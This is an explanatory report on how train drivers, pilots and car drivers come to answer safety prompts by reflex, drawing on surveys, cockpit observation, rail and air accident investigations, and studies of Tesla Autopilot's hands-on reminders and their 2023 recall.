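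The click-through rates are now mainly of historical interest. Google soon tested six versions of Chrome's certificate warning, including a close copy of Firefox's, and has since replaced the design that 70% of users clicked past. Free certificates are also now widely available, so website owners have less reason to use the untrusted ones that caused the most common error in 2013.

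## Observation and surveys in train cabs and cockpits

Researchers have asked train drivers about their habits and sat behind pilots in flight, and have found routines that usage records would miss, such as answering a checklist item without looking at it.

British trains have an Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds in the cab when the train passes over a magnet in the track before a signal. McLeod, Walker and Mills explain in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS* that a bell or chime means the signal is green, while a steady horn means it is yellow, double yellow or red. When the horn sounds, the driver must press a button within a few seconds, or the train brakes automatically. Pressing the button cancels the braking and changes an indicator on the driver's desk, nicknamed the sunflower, to remind the driver that the last warning was a horn.

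Pressing the button, like releasing the vigilance pedal, is a renewal with a fail-closed default. The press is supposed to show more than a pedal release does, because the horn tells the driver that the train may need to slow down. But once the driver presses the button, AWS leaves the braking entirely to the driver. It will stop the train if the driver collapses, but not if the driver cancels the warning without thinking and carries on towards a red signal.

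The risk of reflexive cancelling has been known for decades. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, quotes a 1965 book by G. F. Allen about lines so busy that trains meet one yellow signal after another. Allen warned of frequent cancelling "degenerating into a reflex action" that no longer meant anything to the driver.

### Cancelling before the horn

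McLeod and colleagues asked 277 drivers whether they had ever cancelled an AWS warning "automatically", and 155 (56%) said yes. Most of the 155 said it had happened only a few times. About a fifth said it happened at least monthly, which is roughly 12% of all drivers surveyed, and 2% said it happened every day.

These answers probably understate the habit. A driver who cancelled just ten warnings a shift would cancel more than 2,000 a year, and could not count the ones they cancelled without noticing. Drivers may also have been reluctant to admit to inattention. But some may have taken "automatically" to mean quickly and skilfully rather than without attention. The survey is good evidence that drivers recognise the experience, but it doesn't reliably measure how often it occurs.

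Recordings from a train's data recorder, which don't rely on the driver's memory, covered 11 horn warnings. In seven cases, the driver was already pressing the button when the horn sounded. In the other four, the average response took 0.60 seconds and the slowest took 0.89. The driver also pressed the button once after a bell, which requires no response.

McLeod and colleagues suggest that the driver saw the magnet ahead and pressed in anticipation. An early press is therefore some evidence that the driver was watching the track, but not that the driver took in the warning, because the driver had not yet heard whether the sound would be a bell or a horn. Similarly, engineers in the 2024 American simulator study typically pressed the alerter button during a silent countdown.

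The recordings capture a particular driver, route and day, so the figure of seven out of 11 can't be generalized to British drivers. They also contain no case in which the driver began braking before the horn. McLeod and colleagues expected early braking to be fairly common, since drivers can often see a signal well before they reach the magnet, and could not explain its absence.

An eye-movement study by Merat and colleagues, summarised in the companion paper, suggests that the horn still helps to some extent. At a significant proportion of signals, drivers were attending to something else until the sound drew their attention, although witnesses at a rail accident inquiry had maintained that drivers would always be looking at a signal before AWS sounded. This is compatible with the evidence that drivers anticipate the horn, because they may anticipate it at some signals and be surprised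 by it at others.

### One sound with many meanings

Drivers were often right to cancel a warning quickly. In five of the 11 recorded cases, the driver accelerated during or after the cancellation, and in only three cases the driver immediately started to brake. McLeod and colleagues consider the acceleration mostly appropriate, because many warnings call for no braking.

This is partly because British railways had extended AWS beyond signals, so the same horn also warned of permanent, temporary and emergency speed restrictions and of certain level crossings. At some sites the speed limit dropped from 90 mph, but trains could not get above 60 mph before they reached the lower limit. Drivers there heard the horn, pressed the button and carried on as before. Where trains queued behind an emergency speed restriction, drivers might cancel several warnings in a row while already moving slowly.

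The sunflower can't resolve the confusion because it shows only that the last warning was a horn, not what the horn was for. Suppose a driver passes a yellow signal that is usually green, and soon afterwards gets a horn for a speed restriction that never requires braking. If the driver connects the sunflower with the speed restriction and forgets the yellow signal, the train may reach the next signal, now red, too fast to stop. McLeod and colleagues call it a *mode error* when a driver correctly cancels a warning and then misinterprets the situation. Such a driver may be fully alert, so the button press can be good evidence of presence and attention even when the driver's judgment is wrong.

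More than three quarters of the drivers surveyed had come across an unexpected AWS magnet, and 16% had been confused about what a warning meant. About a third of the places that confused them involved one of the extended uses. But the extended uses accounted for only about 20% of the reasons drivers gave for cancelling warnings automatically. Other reasons included personal factors, the number of warnings and long runs of caution signals. The horn's many meanings therefore explain only part of the automatic cancelling, and drivers might well do it even if AWS covered signals alone.

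McLeod and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios, based largely on discussions with drivers, and checked each for 18 conditions that could make a mode error more likely. The most common were expectations about the route, uncertainty about what a warning referred to, a sunflower with more than one possible meaning, and warnings that needed no action. The researchers assumed that more of these conditions meant more risk, so the exercise shows how errors could happen but not how often.

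The researchers conclude that extending AWS clearly increased the risk of passing red signals. This is plausible, but their evidence is mainly drivers' reports and their own analysis, and they don't compare incident rates before and after the change. The drivers thought the network would be less safe if AWS applied only to signals. The extra warnings may have prevented some errors and caused others, and the survey can't show which effect was larger.

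### How challenge-response works

In an airline cockpit, a pilot reading a checklist gives the prompt that a horn gives in a train cab. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes the usual challenge-response method. The pilots first set the controls from memory, often working across the panels in a fixed order. One pilot then reads an item from the list, both check the control or instrument, and the other pilot announces its state. On the landing checklist, for example, one pilot reads "landing gear" and the other answers "down, three green", meaning that three green lights confirm the wheels are locked in place.

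Pilots can also use a *do-list*, which they read and carry out one step at a time. A pilot hears "flaps", moves the lever and announces the new position. This method relies less on memory, but if an interruption makes the pilots skip a line, they may never set that control. With challenge-response, the pilots set up the cockpit first and then both check each listed control, so one stays unset only if they forget it during setup and miss it again on the checklist.

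Both protections depend on the pilots looking at what they are checking. If the responding pilot answers from memory and the other keeps reading the card, the conversation sounds right even though neither pilot has checked anything.

### Reciting the checklist

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews at one American airline on 72 flights, about 140 hours in all. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read incident reports. They described what crews did without counting how often they did it.

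Pilots often answered a checklist challenge the instant they heard it, especially during the busy approach to landing. Some called out several items together and got a string of answers back. Others recited the whole checklist from memory. At night, some took out the checklist card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Some still reached for the card out of habit, but only touched it before reciting its contents.

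A few pilots seemed to know that their answers were unreliable. They went through all the challenges and responses quickly, and only then checked the controls to see whether their answers were true. Checking late is better than never checking, but it depends on their having a quiet moment afterwards.

Many of the pilots interviewed also said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, perceived it as correct and answered accordingly. For example, a pilot who has found the flap lever at 5 degrees on hundreds of flights may look at a lever set to zero and say "flaps, 5". Nearly all agreed that running a checklist often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song". Automatization could explain why pilots answer fluently, and the low-prevalence effect could explain why they miss wrong settings.

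Repetition also seems to affect how pilots regard the checklist. Pilots on short routes might go through the checklists three to ten times a day, compared with once or twice on long routes, where pilots were more willing to accept a long and detailed list. Frequency may not be the only reason, because pilots on long routes also had more to lose from a mistake. A crew over an ocean can't easily divert to another airport.

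Shortening the list can create a different problem. Degani observed six crews on the Boeing 757, and two of them each skipped the checklists for most of one flight, leaving the card in its slot. The airline's 757 list was very short, and Degani and Wiener thought this tempted crews to memorise it. Both flights were also brief and came at the end of the day, with the captain in the supporting role, so the length of the list can't fully explain why the crews skipped it.

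### Counting mistakes from the jump seat

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat and recorded every departure from written procedure, however small. The total was 899, of which 194 involved checklists, and the table includes only those 194.

| What the crew did | Times observed | Times someone corrected it |
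|---|---|---|
| Set the controls while reading the list, instead of beforehand | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 | 7 |
| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Failed to start the list | 13 | 10 |

Crews usually noticed when nobody had started a checklist, but they seldom corrected one that was under way and sounded normal. They deviated most often by turning a challenge-response checklist into a do-list, which saved time but lost the benefit of dealing with each item twice.

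These numbers are small compared with the number of opportunities for error. At one of the airlines, the checklists for a complete flight required 117 responses. If that was typical, the 60 flights involved about 7,000 responses, and the 43 careless or wrong ones were roughly 1 in 160. This rate doesn't measure how often pilots missed a wrong setting, because nearly all their answers would have been correct whether or not they looked.

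The true rate of empty answers is probably higher than 1 in 160. Berman used head direction to judge where pilots were looking, so he could not detect a pilot who faced the right switch but did not register its position. This may be why the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed described automatic checking as common while Berman saw little of it.

People may also behave better when someone is watching. Berman made 39 of the 60 observations as part of a safety audit, and he needed the crew's permission for every flight. Captains flew the aircraft on 37 of the flights and first officers on 23. The imbalance could be due to chance, but Dismukes and Berman suggest that some captains may have chosen to fly once they learned about the observer. Degani and Wiener tried to limit this problem by not telling crews exactly what they were studying. Two crews still skipped their checklists in front of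 an observer, which suggests that they saw nothing unusual in doing so.

A single observer introduces other errors. Berman noticed more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best. When the crew was busy, he sometimes could not watch everything because he was taking notes. His count may therefore be least complete for the times when careless checking was most likely.

Crews on late flights did not deviate significantly more often than others, although only 15 flights were late. Pilots in their first year in a particular aircraft and rank made about as many deviations as those with more time in the job. If habits decayed steadily with years of repetition, the newer pilots should have made fewer deviations. But they had substantial flying experience before they joined these airlines, so their checklist habits could already have been well established.

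Crews who checked carelessly before takeoff also tended to do so afterwards. The correlation between the two counts was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some crews therefore seem more prone to careless checking than others, although the conditions on a particular flight could also affect both counts.

### Why careless answers persist

Pilots seldom find out that they have stopped checking. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 flights and found that 460 (89%) had no visible effect, usually because the control was already in the right position or another safeguard worked. A pilot who answers without looking therefore usually gets the same result as one who looks, and has little reason to notice that the habit has changed.

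Reliable equipment can have the same effect. One pilot must call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude at which it should level off, just before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time, often by making it only after the chime. The chime depends on someone having set the autopilot correctly, so a call that follows it is not an independent check. Pilots probably also miss the call because they have little time to make it and other tasks often compete for their attention.

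Part of the second pilot's job is to catch the first one's mistakes. Captains monitoring a first officer's flying caught 27.9% of the first officer's deviations of all kinds, while first officers monitoring a captain caught 12.1%. First officers may notice fewer mistakes or be less willing to mention them. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator research in which both ranks most often explained their silence by saying the error was too minor to need a response. A second approver does not double the scrutiny if that person defers to the first or wants to avoid an awkward conversation.

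### Answers that require a look

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer a checklist item with its actual state or value instead of "checked" or "set". They quote a tired crew who had left the previous landing speed in the autopilot. When the checklist reached airspeed, the pilots looked at their instruments and one replied "checked and set". The crew discovered the mistake only during takeoff. Reading out the number would have taken no longer and would have given the other pilot something to compare with the correct speed.

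A one-word answer is especially uninformative when a checklist item covers several controls. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) imagine a pilot who hears "Pressurization?", glances at one selector and answers "Set", although the panel has another selector and six switches. One of the observed airlines replaced a vague pressurization response with "On and Auto", which was more specific but, in the researchers' view, still didn't direct attention to everything the pilot had to check. Splitting the item in two would help, but it would make the list longer and give pilots more lines to skip.

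Neither pair of researchers tested whether pilots check more carefully when they must state a value instead of saying "checked", and the benefit may be limited. "Down, three green" is the right answer on every normal landing, so a pilot can recite it as easily as "checked". A takeoff speed is harder to recite because it changes with the aircraft's weight. But some pilots in the 2010 study said "set" even where the procedure required a number, so pilots may also stop following the rule.

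The Pro-Active Automatic Warning System, an experimental British system, applied a similar idea to trains. According to McLeod and colleagues, it required the driver, in effect, to report which signal was coming up. This is better evidence of attention than pressing the same button for every warning. But on a clear line, a driver who always answered "green" would nearly always be right, so correct answers would be convincing evidence of attention only if the signals varied.

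Degani and Wiener also advise pilots to touch each control as they check it, because the hand guides the eye to the right item and helps keep it there. Berman saw a first officer point carefully at each switch on the overhead panel, which focused both pilots' attention on it. The support for this advice is a sensible argument and one good example, without a comparison between crews who touch the controls and crews who don't. The pilots who touched the checklist card and then recited it from memory show that a gesture can continue after the checking has stopped.

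Other physical reminders have the same weakness. Several pilots in the 2010 study switched on a light after receiving clearance to land, so that the switch would later remind them that they had it. Only one habitually checked the switch at the same point in every approach. For the others, the reminder worked only if they happened to notice it.

Japanese railway workers have for many decades used a practice called pointing and calling, in which they point at a signal or instrument and say its state aloud. The biomedical engineering society EMBS describes a 1994 railway institute experiment that tested calling alone and pointing alone as precautions on a simple task. With no precautions, workers made 2.38 errors per 100 actions, a rate high enough for researchers to measure a change without waiting for rare failures on real trains.

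An experiment of this kind can isolate the effect of the gesture better than observation in a cockpit. But the participants were following an instruction they had just received, while a railway worker may have pointed at the same signal thousands of times. To find out whether the practice still works after that much repetition, researchers would need to occasionally show experienced workers a wrong setting and record whether they notice it as they point.

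## Accident investigations

An accident report can reconstruct a single failure second by second. Recorders show when a driver pressed a button or what a pilot answered, and the wreckage shows how the controls were actually set. This evidence can prove that a person acknowledged a warning and then continued into the danger, but it can't show how often people do this. Berman saw careless checklist answers on ordinary flights, and no accident investigator would have heard about them.

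Investigators often find it easier to establish what a person did than why the person failed. Habituation, sleep, confusion and a badly placed signal can all result in the same recorded button press. Events just before and after the press sometimes help investigators tell these causes apart.

### Three cancelled warnings at Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a commuter train left London's Paddington station, passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit a high-speed train coming the other way. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400. In *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, Stanton and Walker reconstruct the commuter train's journey from its data recorder and the signalling records.

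The Automatic Warning System brakes the train unless the driver cancels its horn. The horn sounded before three signals in a row, and the driver cancelled it each time.

| Signal | What the driver did after cancelling the horn |
|---|---|
| Double yellow | Shut off power and braked gently, from 44 to 39 mph |
| Single yellow | Coasted for about 30 seconds, when drivers would normally start slowing to stop |
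| Red | Applied power, then accelerated past the signal at full power |

Thirty-six seconds after selecting full power, the driver shut it off and applied the emergency brake. The trains collided five seconds later.

The driver is unlikely to have been asleep, because he kept adjusting the power between warnings. The public inquiry, chaired by Lord Cullen, had no doubt that he believed the last signal allowed him to proceed. But he had just cancelled a horn, and he evidently didn't notice that this contradicted his belief, since a green signal would have produced a chime.

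Reflexive cancelling could explain this, since more than half of the drivers McLeod and colleagues surveyed admitted to it. But this driver had qualified only about two weeks earlier, so he had not had years to form the habit. He had also responded sensibly to the first horn by slowing down.

Cullen put more weight on the signal. It was hard to see, and low sunlight was shining on it that morning. Other drivers had passed it at red eight times in about six years. A driver who cancels horns by reflex does so at every signal on the route, so a cluster of errors at one signal suggests that something was wrong with that signal.

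Stanton and Walker propose a chain of confusions instead. Two speed restriction signs stood just before the red signal, and the driver may have thought the horn referred to them. He may also have forgotten that the previous signal was yellow and wrongly believed he had set a reminder switch that prevents the driver from applying power. This account fits the recordings, but so do others, and nobody can question the driver. Cullen acknowledged that he could not fully explain the driver's actions.

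The explanation for an accident affects the choice of remedy. Ian Maxwell, who worked on safety standards at Railtrack, the company that then ran Britain's tracks, recalls preparing a new version of the signal-sighting standard as the inquiry's report approached. A clearer signal does much less for a driver who has stopped looking for it than for one who is still looking.

### Reflexive resets at Sugar Valley

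The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has suggested that a train engineer can reset an alerter while asleep. Its main example is a collision near Sugar Valley, Georgia, at 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, which killed three people. According to the NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991), the engineer of a freight train entered a siding where he should have waited for another train to pass. He called out the red signal at the far end as "all stop", and the conductor repeated the words. The engineer next remembered seeing the signal and the other train's headlight.

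The two men had correctly identified the signal and confirmed it aloud, as pilots do with a checklist, which is more than pressing a button. Tests found that a crew could first see the signal from 1,385 feet away, a distance the train would have covered in about 35 seconds. If the engineer's memory was accurate, their confirmation had become useless by the end of that time.

The engineer had been awake for more than 17 hours. The NTSB concluded that he probably had a microsleep or was distracted, and gave the probable cause as his failure to stop because he was "asleep, distracted, or inattentive". Its investigators reasoned that the alerter's flashing light could have triggered a familiar response, such as touching a switch, without fully waking him. They relied partly on sleep researcher Donald Tepas's testimony that sleeping people can respond by reflex to a well-known signal.

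The timing gives this theory little support. The engineer last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet before the collision and applied the emergency brake 361 feet before it. At the train's average speed of 27 mph, about 54 seconds passed between the two actions, but the alerter's light was not due until 60 seconds after the last control movement. He may therefore have had no warning to reset during the final approach. He testified that he reset the alerter earlier, about midway through the siding, but nobody can tell whether he was fully awake when he did.

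The Sugar Valley accident is therefore weaker evidence than the German laboratory recordings, in which drowsy people roused themselves briefly to release the pedal. The NTSB said only that the engineer "could have" cancelled the alerter in his sleep.

The NTSB proposed an alerter that required a "cognitive" response, meaning one that a person could not give without thinking. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the Federal Railroad Administration approved money for a prototype, but the contractor withdrew because it saw no market for one. Railroads were expected to adopt systems that stop trains automatically, and the agency decided to focus on those systems and a project on fatigue. The NTSB classed this response as unacceptable and repeated its request in 1999, after another engineer had probably fallen asleep in a siding at Delia, Kansas. That locomotive had no alerter, so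 the accident provided no further evidence about reflexive resets.

### An automatic horn at Hoxie

At Hoxie, Arkansas, an automatic horn system supplied the renewals by resetting the locomotive's alerter. American freight trains sound a pattern of long and short horn blasts when they approach a road crossing, and many locomotives have a *horn sequencer* that repeats the pattern until somebody turns it off. Sounding the horn by hand resets the alerter. On a series of 40 Union Pacific locomotives, the manufacturer had wired the sequencer so that every automatic blast reset the alerter too.

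At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound train led by one of these locomotives passed a flashing yellow signal, a yellow signal and a red signal, and then struck a northbound train. Both members of the southbound crew died. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), the engineer had turned on the sequencer nearly five minutes before the impact, and it ran for about four minutes.

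At 45 mph, the alerter should have given a warning after 53 seconds without activity. The horn kept restarting the timer, so the alerter would have registered an unresponsive crew as active. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) quotes Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, complaining that alerters were treating automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

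Somebody turned off the horn 44 seconds before the collision, leaving too little time for the alerter to complete another cycle. The Federal Railroad Administration's preliminary account identified two earlier periods in which the alerter could have sounded and then stopped the train. NTSB investigators later said a working alerter would have warned the crew at least three times, according to Insurance Journal's report on the board's hearing, *NTSB* (2016).

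The NTSB concluded in *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* that the engineer and conductor had both fallen asleep. The engineer had inadequately treated sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and the conductor had been working irregular hours. The crew had failed to answer a routine radio message from another train.

But somebody changed the throttle setting while the horn was sounding, and somebody turned off the horn after the train had passed a crossing, as an alert engineer would. At the hearing, the NTSB's medical officer compared turning off the horn to hitting a snooze button. The comparison is plausible, but if it is right, a correctly wired alerter might not have saved the crew, because a person who can silence a horn while barely awake may also be able to reset an alerter.

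The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* concluded instead that fatigue was "not probable" for either man. The agency's fatigue software used work histories and assumed default sleep times for anyone who had not supplied their own. Neither man could supply his after the crash, and the defaults would probably have missed the effects of poor sleep. The software also rated fatigue as probable for the northbound engineer, whose train handling the investigators considered correct. The NTSB's explanation is stronger because it takes account of the other engineer's medical condition and the missed signals, though it remains an inference.

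The alerter stayed silent because the locomotive's wiring reset it automatically, whether or not the engineer was attentive, so habituation is not needed to explain the silence. Federal rules prohibited such resets but would not apply to locomotives of that age until 2017. Union Pacific modified the locomotives, and the Federal Railroad Administration advised other freight railroads to check theirs. The NTSB also renewed its call for positive train control, which can stop a train even if the crew does not respond.

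### Three takeoffs without flaps

Airliners normally take off with their wing flaps and slats extended, which adds lift at low speed. In three well-known accidents, the crew tried to take off without extending them, and a horn that should have warned the pilots did not sound. The three crews differed in what they had said about the flaps beforehand.

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed after taking off from Detroit on 16 August 1987 without its flaps extended, killing 156 people, two of them on the ground. The taxi checklist included the flaps, but the cockpit recording contained no mention of them and no sign that either pilot had called for the checklist or read it. The crew had been dealing with a runway change and had missed a turn while taxiing. The NTSB blamed their failure to use the checklist and also cited a loss of electrical power to the warning system, which it could not explain.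 An interruption or a memory lapse fits the recording better than rubber-stamping does, because nobody approved anything. The board recommended research into whether some ways of presenting checklists work better than others, which Degani and Wiener later studied.

Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed on takeoff from Dallas–Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. When the flight engineer read out "flaps", the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". This should have meant that two gauges showed the flaps at 15 degrees and a light confirmed that the slats were out, but the wreckage showed that the flaps were retracted.

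The first officer stated a value, as Degani and Wiener recommend, but 15 degrees was a common takeoff setting, so he could still recite it. He may have answered without looking, or looked and seen what he expected to see; the recording doesn't show which. The NTSB cited the failure of the warning system and poor cockpit discipline, including long conversations unrelated to the flight. It also criticised Delta for being slow to improve its checklists and training.

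Spanair Flight 5022 crashed on takeoff from Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had earlier returned to the stand because of an overheating temperature probe. As they prepared to leave again, the captain interrupted a checklist just before the flap item by telling the first officer to request permission to taxi, and the crew missed that check. In the final check before takeoff, the first officer recited the planned flap setting, although the flaps were still retracted. Spanish investigators attributed the crash to a loss of control after the crew failed to configure the aircraft correctly. They recommended that no single fault should be able to disable the takeoff warning without the crew knowing.

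The crew missed the first opportunity to catch the mistake because they were interrupted, and the last because they recited the answer to the final check. Changing the wording of that answer would not have prevented the interruption, and protecting the earlier checklist from interruptions would not have made the final check more careful.

Estimating the frequency of careless checks from crashes would also be misleading, because the horns did not sound in these accidents. A crew that forgot the flaps and heard the horn would normally stop, extend them and take off safely, so these reports include only crews whose mistake got past both the checklist and the horn.

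### The habit behind the Bedford crash

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. They should have discovered this before takeoff by moving the controls through their full range, but they did not do this check. After realising the controls were locked, they took too long to abandon the takeoff.

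A recorder on the aircraft had also stored data from earlier flights. The NTSB found that these two pilots had skipped all or part of the control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. It named their habitual failure to follow checklists as a contributing factor, along with a gust-lock design that let them apply more power than it should have.

The Bedford data are stronger evidence of a habit than the airline recordings. A single false answer could be a rare lapse by a normally careful pilot, but the Bedford data cover about 171 incomplete or missing checks that did not end in a crash. The pilots had no observer to perform for, and the investigators didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. The data don't show why the habit developed. The pilots could have been skipping a check that had never revealed a problem, or following a routine that had never included it. They also did not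 falsely confirm the check each time, so this is evidence of skipping a safeguard more than of rubber-stamping it.

Investigators studied these two pilots only because they crashed, so their 98% figure doesn't show what other crews do. The NTSB therefore asked the National Business Aviation Association to examine flight data from other operators. The association's 2016 report covered almost 144,000 flights and found that pilots did only part of the control check before about 16% of takeoffs and skipped it before 2%. The Bedford pilots were far outside the norm, but more than one in six business flights still took off without a full check.

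## Road studies and recall records on hands-on reminders

The Bedford pilots could skip their control check because nothing in the aircraft made them do it. Cars with *partial automation*, by contrast, repeatedly prompt the driver for a response. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer the car and control its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. These cars can travel for many minutes without help, so a driver who has stopped watching usually arrives as safely as one who hasn't.

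### How a car checks its driver

Most of these cars check for a hand on the steering wheel, eyes on the road, or both. A torque sensor measures turning force on the wheel. A capacitive sensor detects the touch of a hand, even if the hand is still. A camera tracks the driver's eyes or head.

Torque is weak evidence of attention. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road closely with a hand resting too lightly for the sensor to detect. A touch sensor would detect the resting hand, but not where the driver is looking. A very small response can also satisfy a torque sensor. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before the 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash that American investigators examined, and it detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

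If the car detects no response, its warnings escalate. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which used steering torque to detect the driver's hands. The car first silently flashes a blue light and displays a message on the central screen to turn the wheel slightly. After about 15 seconds it adds a tone. Two tones follow, then a continuous one as the car slows down, and the driver loses Autopilot for the rest of the trip, a penalty called a *lockout*. Some other cars come to a complete stop and call for help.

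### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how drivers adapt to this sequence. They trained 14 people who had never used partial automation, lent each a Model 3 for a month, and filmed their faces and hands and the road.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three minutes at 60 mph. They ended 98% of these at the silent stage. The rates below are estimates adjusted for differences between drivers, while the lockout figures are raw counts.

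| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Silent reminders became about a quarter more frequent, while escalated ones fell by nearly two thirds. In video recorded around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Glances away from the road and time spent on phones, food and other non-driving activities each rose by 9 points. Drivers who took their hands off again after a reminder did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

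### Attention or the minimum response

On a favourable reading, the reminders trained drivers to pay attention. Long lapses, which leave the most time for a hazard to develop unseen, became rarer. The threat of a lockout may have mattered most for the drivers who needed it. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and responded faster as the month went on. Mueller and colleagues conclude that strong safeguards can lead drivers to behave more safely.

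The less favourable reading is that drivers learned the smallest response that would keep Autopilot running. IIHS president David Harkey takes this view in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, warning against teaching people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The second reading explains more of the data. If drivers had become more attentive, silent reminders should have become rarer too, and hands should have stayed on the wheel longer. Drivers avoided only the lockouts, which take away Autopilot for the rest of the trip, while a silent reminder has almost no consequence for them. Peter and colleagues' drowsy subjects did something similar when they roused themselves to release the train pedal before the horn sounded and the brakes came on.

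Habituation fits less well, because drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. They still noticed the message but had learned how long they could wait for it.

Some of the fall in escalated reminders may have had little to do with attention. In 52% of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the message appeared. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the hands were visible. Some drivers may have thought they were complying, and learned only after a few loud warnings that they had to push on the wheel rather than just hold it.

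The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because they were looking at the screen showing the message. Afterwards the figure rose to 74%.

The study can't show how much the reminders changed behaviour, because no group drove without them. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and growing trust in the automation could have caused much of the extra phone use. IIHS and MIT ran a similar month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, in which some drivers also multitasked more as they grew comfortable with it. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the reminders, so they don't know whether drivers' total inattention rose or fell over whole trips. Two 25-second lapses add up to the same time as ten 5-second lapses, but the shorter ones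 are probably safer.

### Devices that answer for the driver

Some drivers prefer not to respond to the reminders, and companies have sold them devices that imitate the force of a hand on the wheel. One company marketed its device, the Autopilot Buddy, as a "nag reduction device". In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) called the product unsafe and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The company said it had designed the device only for closed tracks, according to Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA*. It later listed the device as discontinued.

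There is no good estimate of how many drivers use such devices. Most may not want one. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which the vast majority of owners who had received reminders said they were helpful, though people may be reluctant to tell a safety organisation otherwise. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that an NBC News investigation found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Such videos are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because most sleeping drivers presumably go unfilmed. They also can't show how the car's check was working at the time.

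The average driver in the Tesla study received 276 reminders in a month, which makes the appeal of such a device easy to see. Buying one could stop all the reminders, but the signal would then no longer be evidence even that a driver was present. The horn sequencer at Hoxie also produced false renewals, but because of a wiring mistake that the crew had not made.

Drivers may be tempted to use an object to answer a check when the checks are a frequent nuisance and the response is simple enough to fake. More frequent checks are more annoying and give drivers more reason to cheat. Designers can instead look for evidence of attention that is harder to fake, or avoid interrupting drivers who are already attentive. A camera could do both, but drivers have fooled one with an artificial face, according to Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* (2026).

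### The Tesla recall and the inquiry into it

NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

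By then Tesla had already recalled the cars. In its filing of 12 December 2023, the company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It offered a remedy in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- a larger warning, higher on the central screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
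- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other traffic controls away from highways
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
- an optional way of turning Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, which makes it more obvious when Autopilot has switched off

The suspension raises the penalty for a long lapse from losing use of the system for one trip to losing it for a week. If drivers behave as they did in the month-long study, this should make escalated warnings rarer but have little effect on brief lapses that end with a nudge. Frequent warnings for inattention can also count towards a suspension, which might discourage drivers from habitually waiting for each reminder, but NHTSA notes that other conditions may apply.

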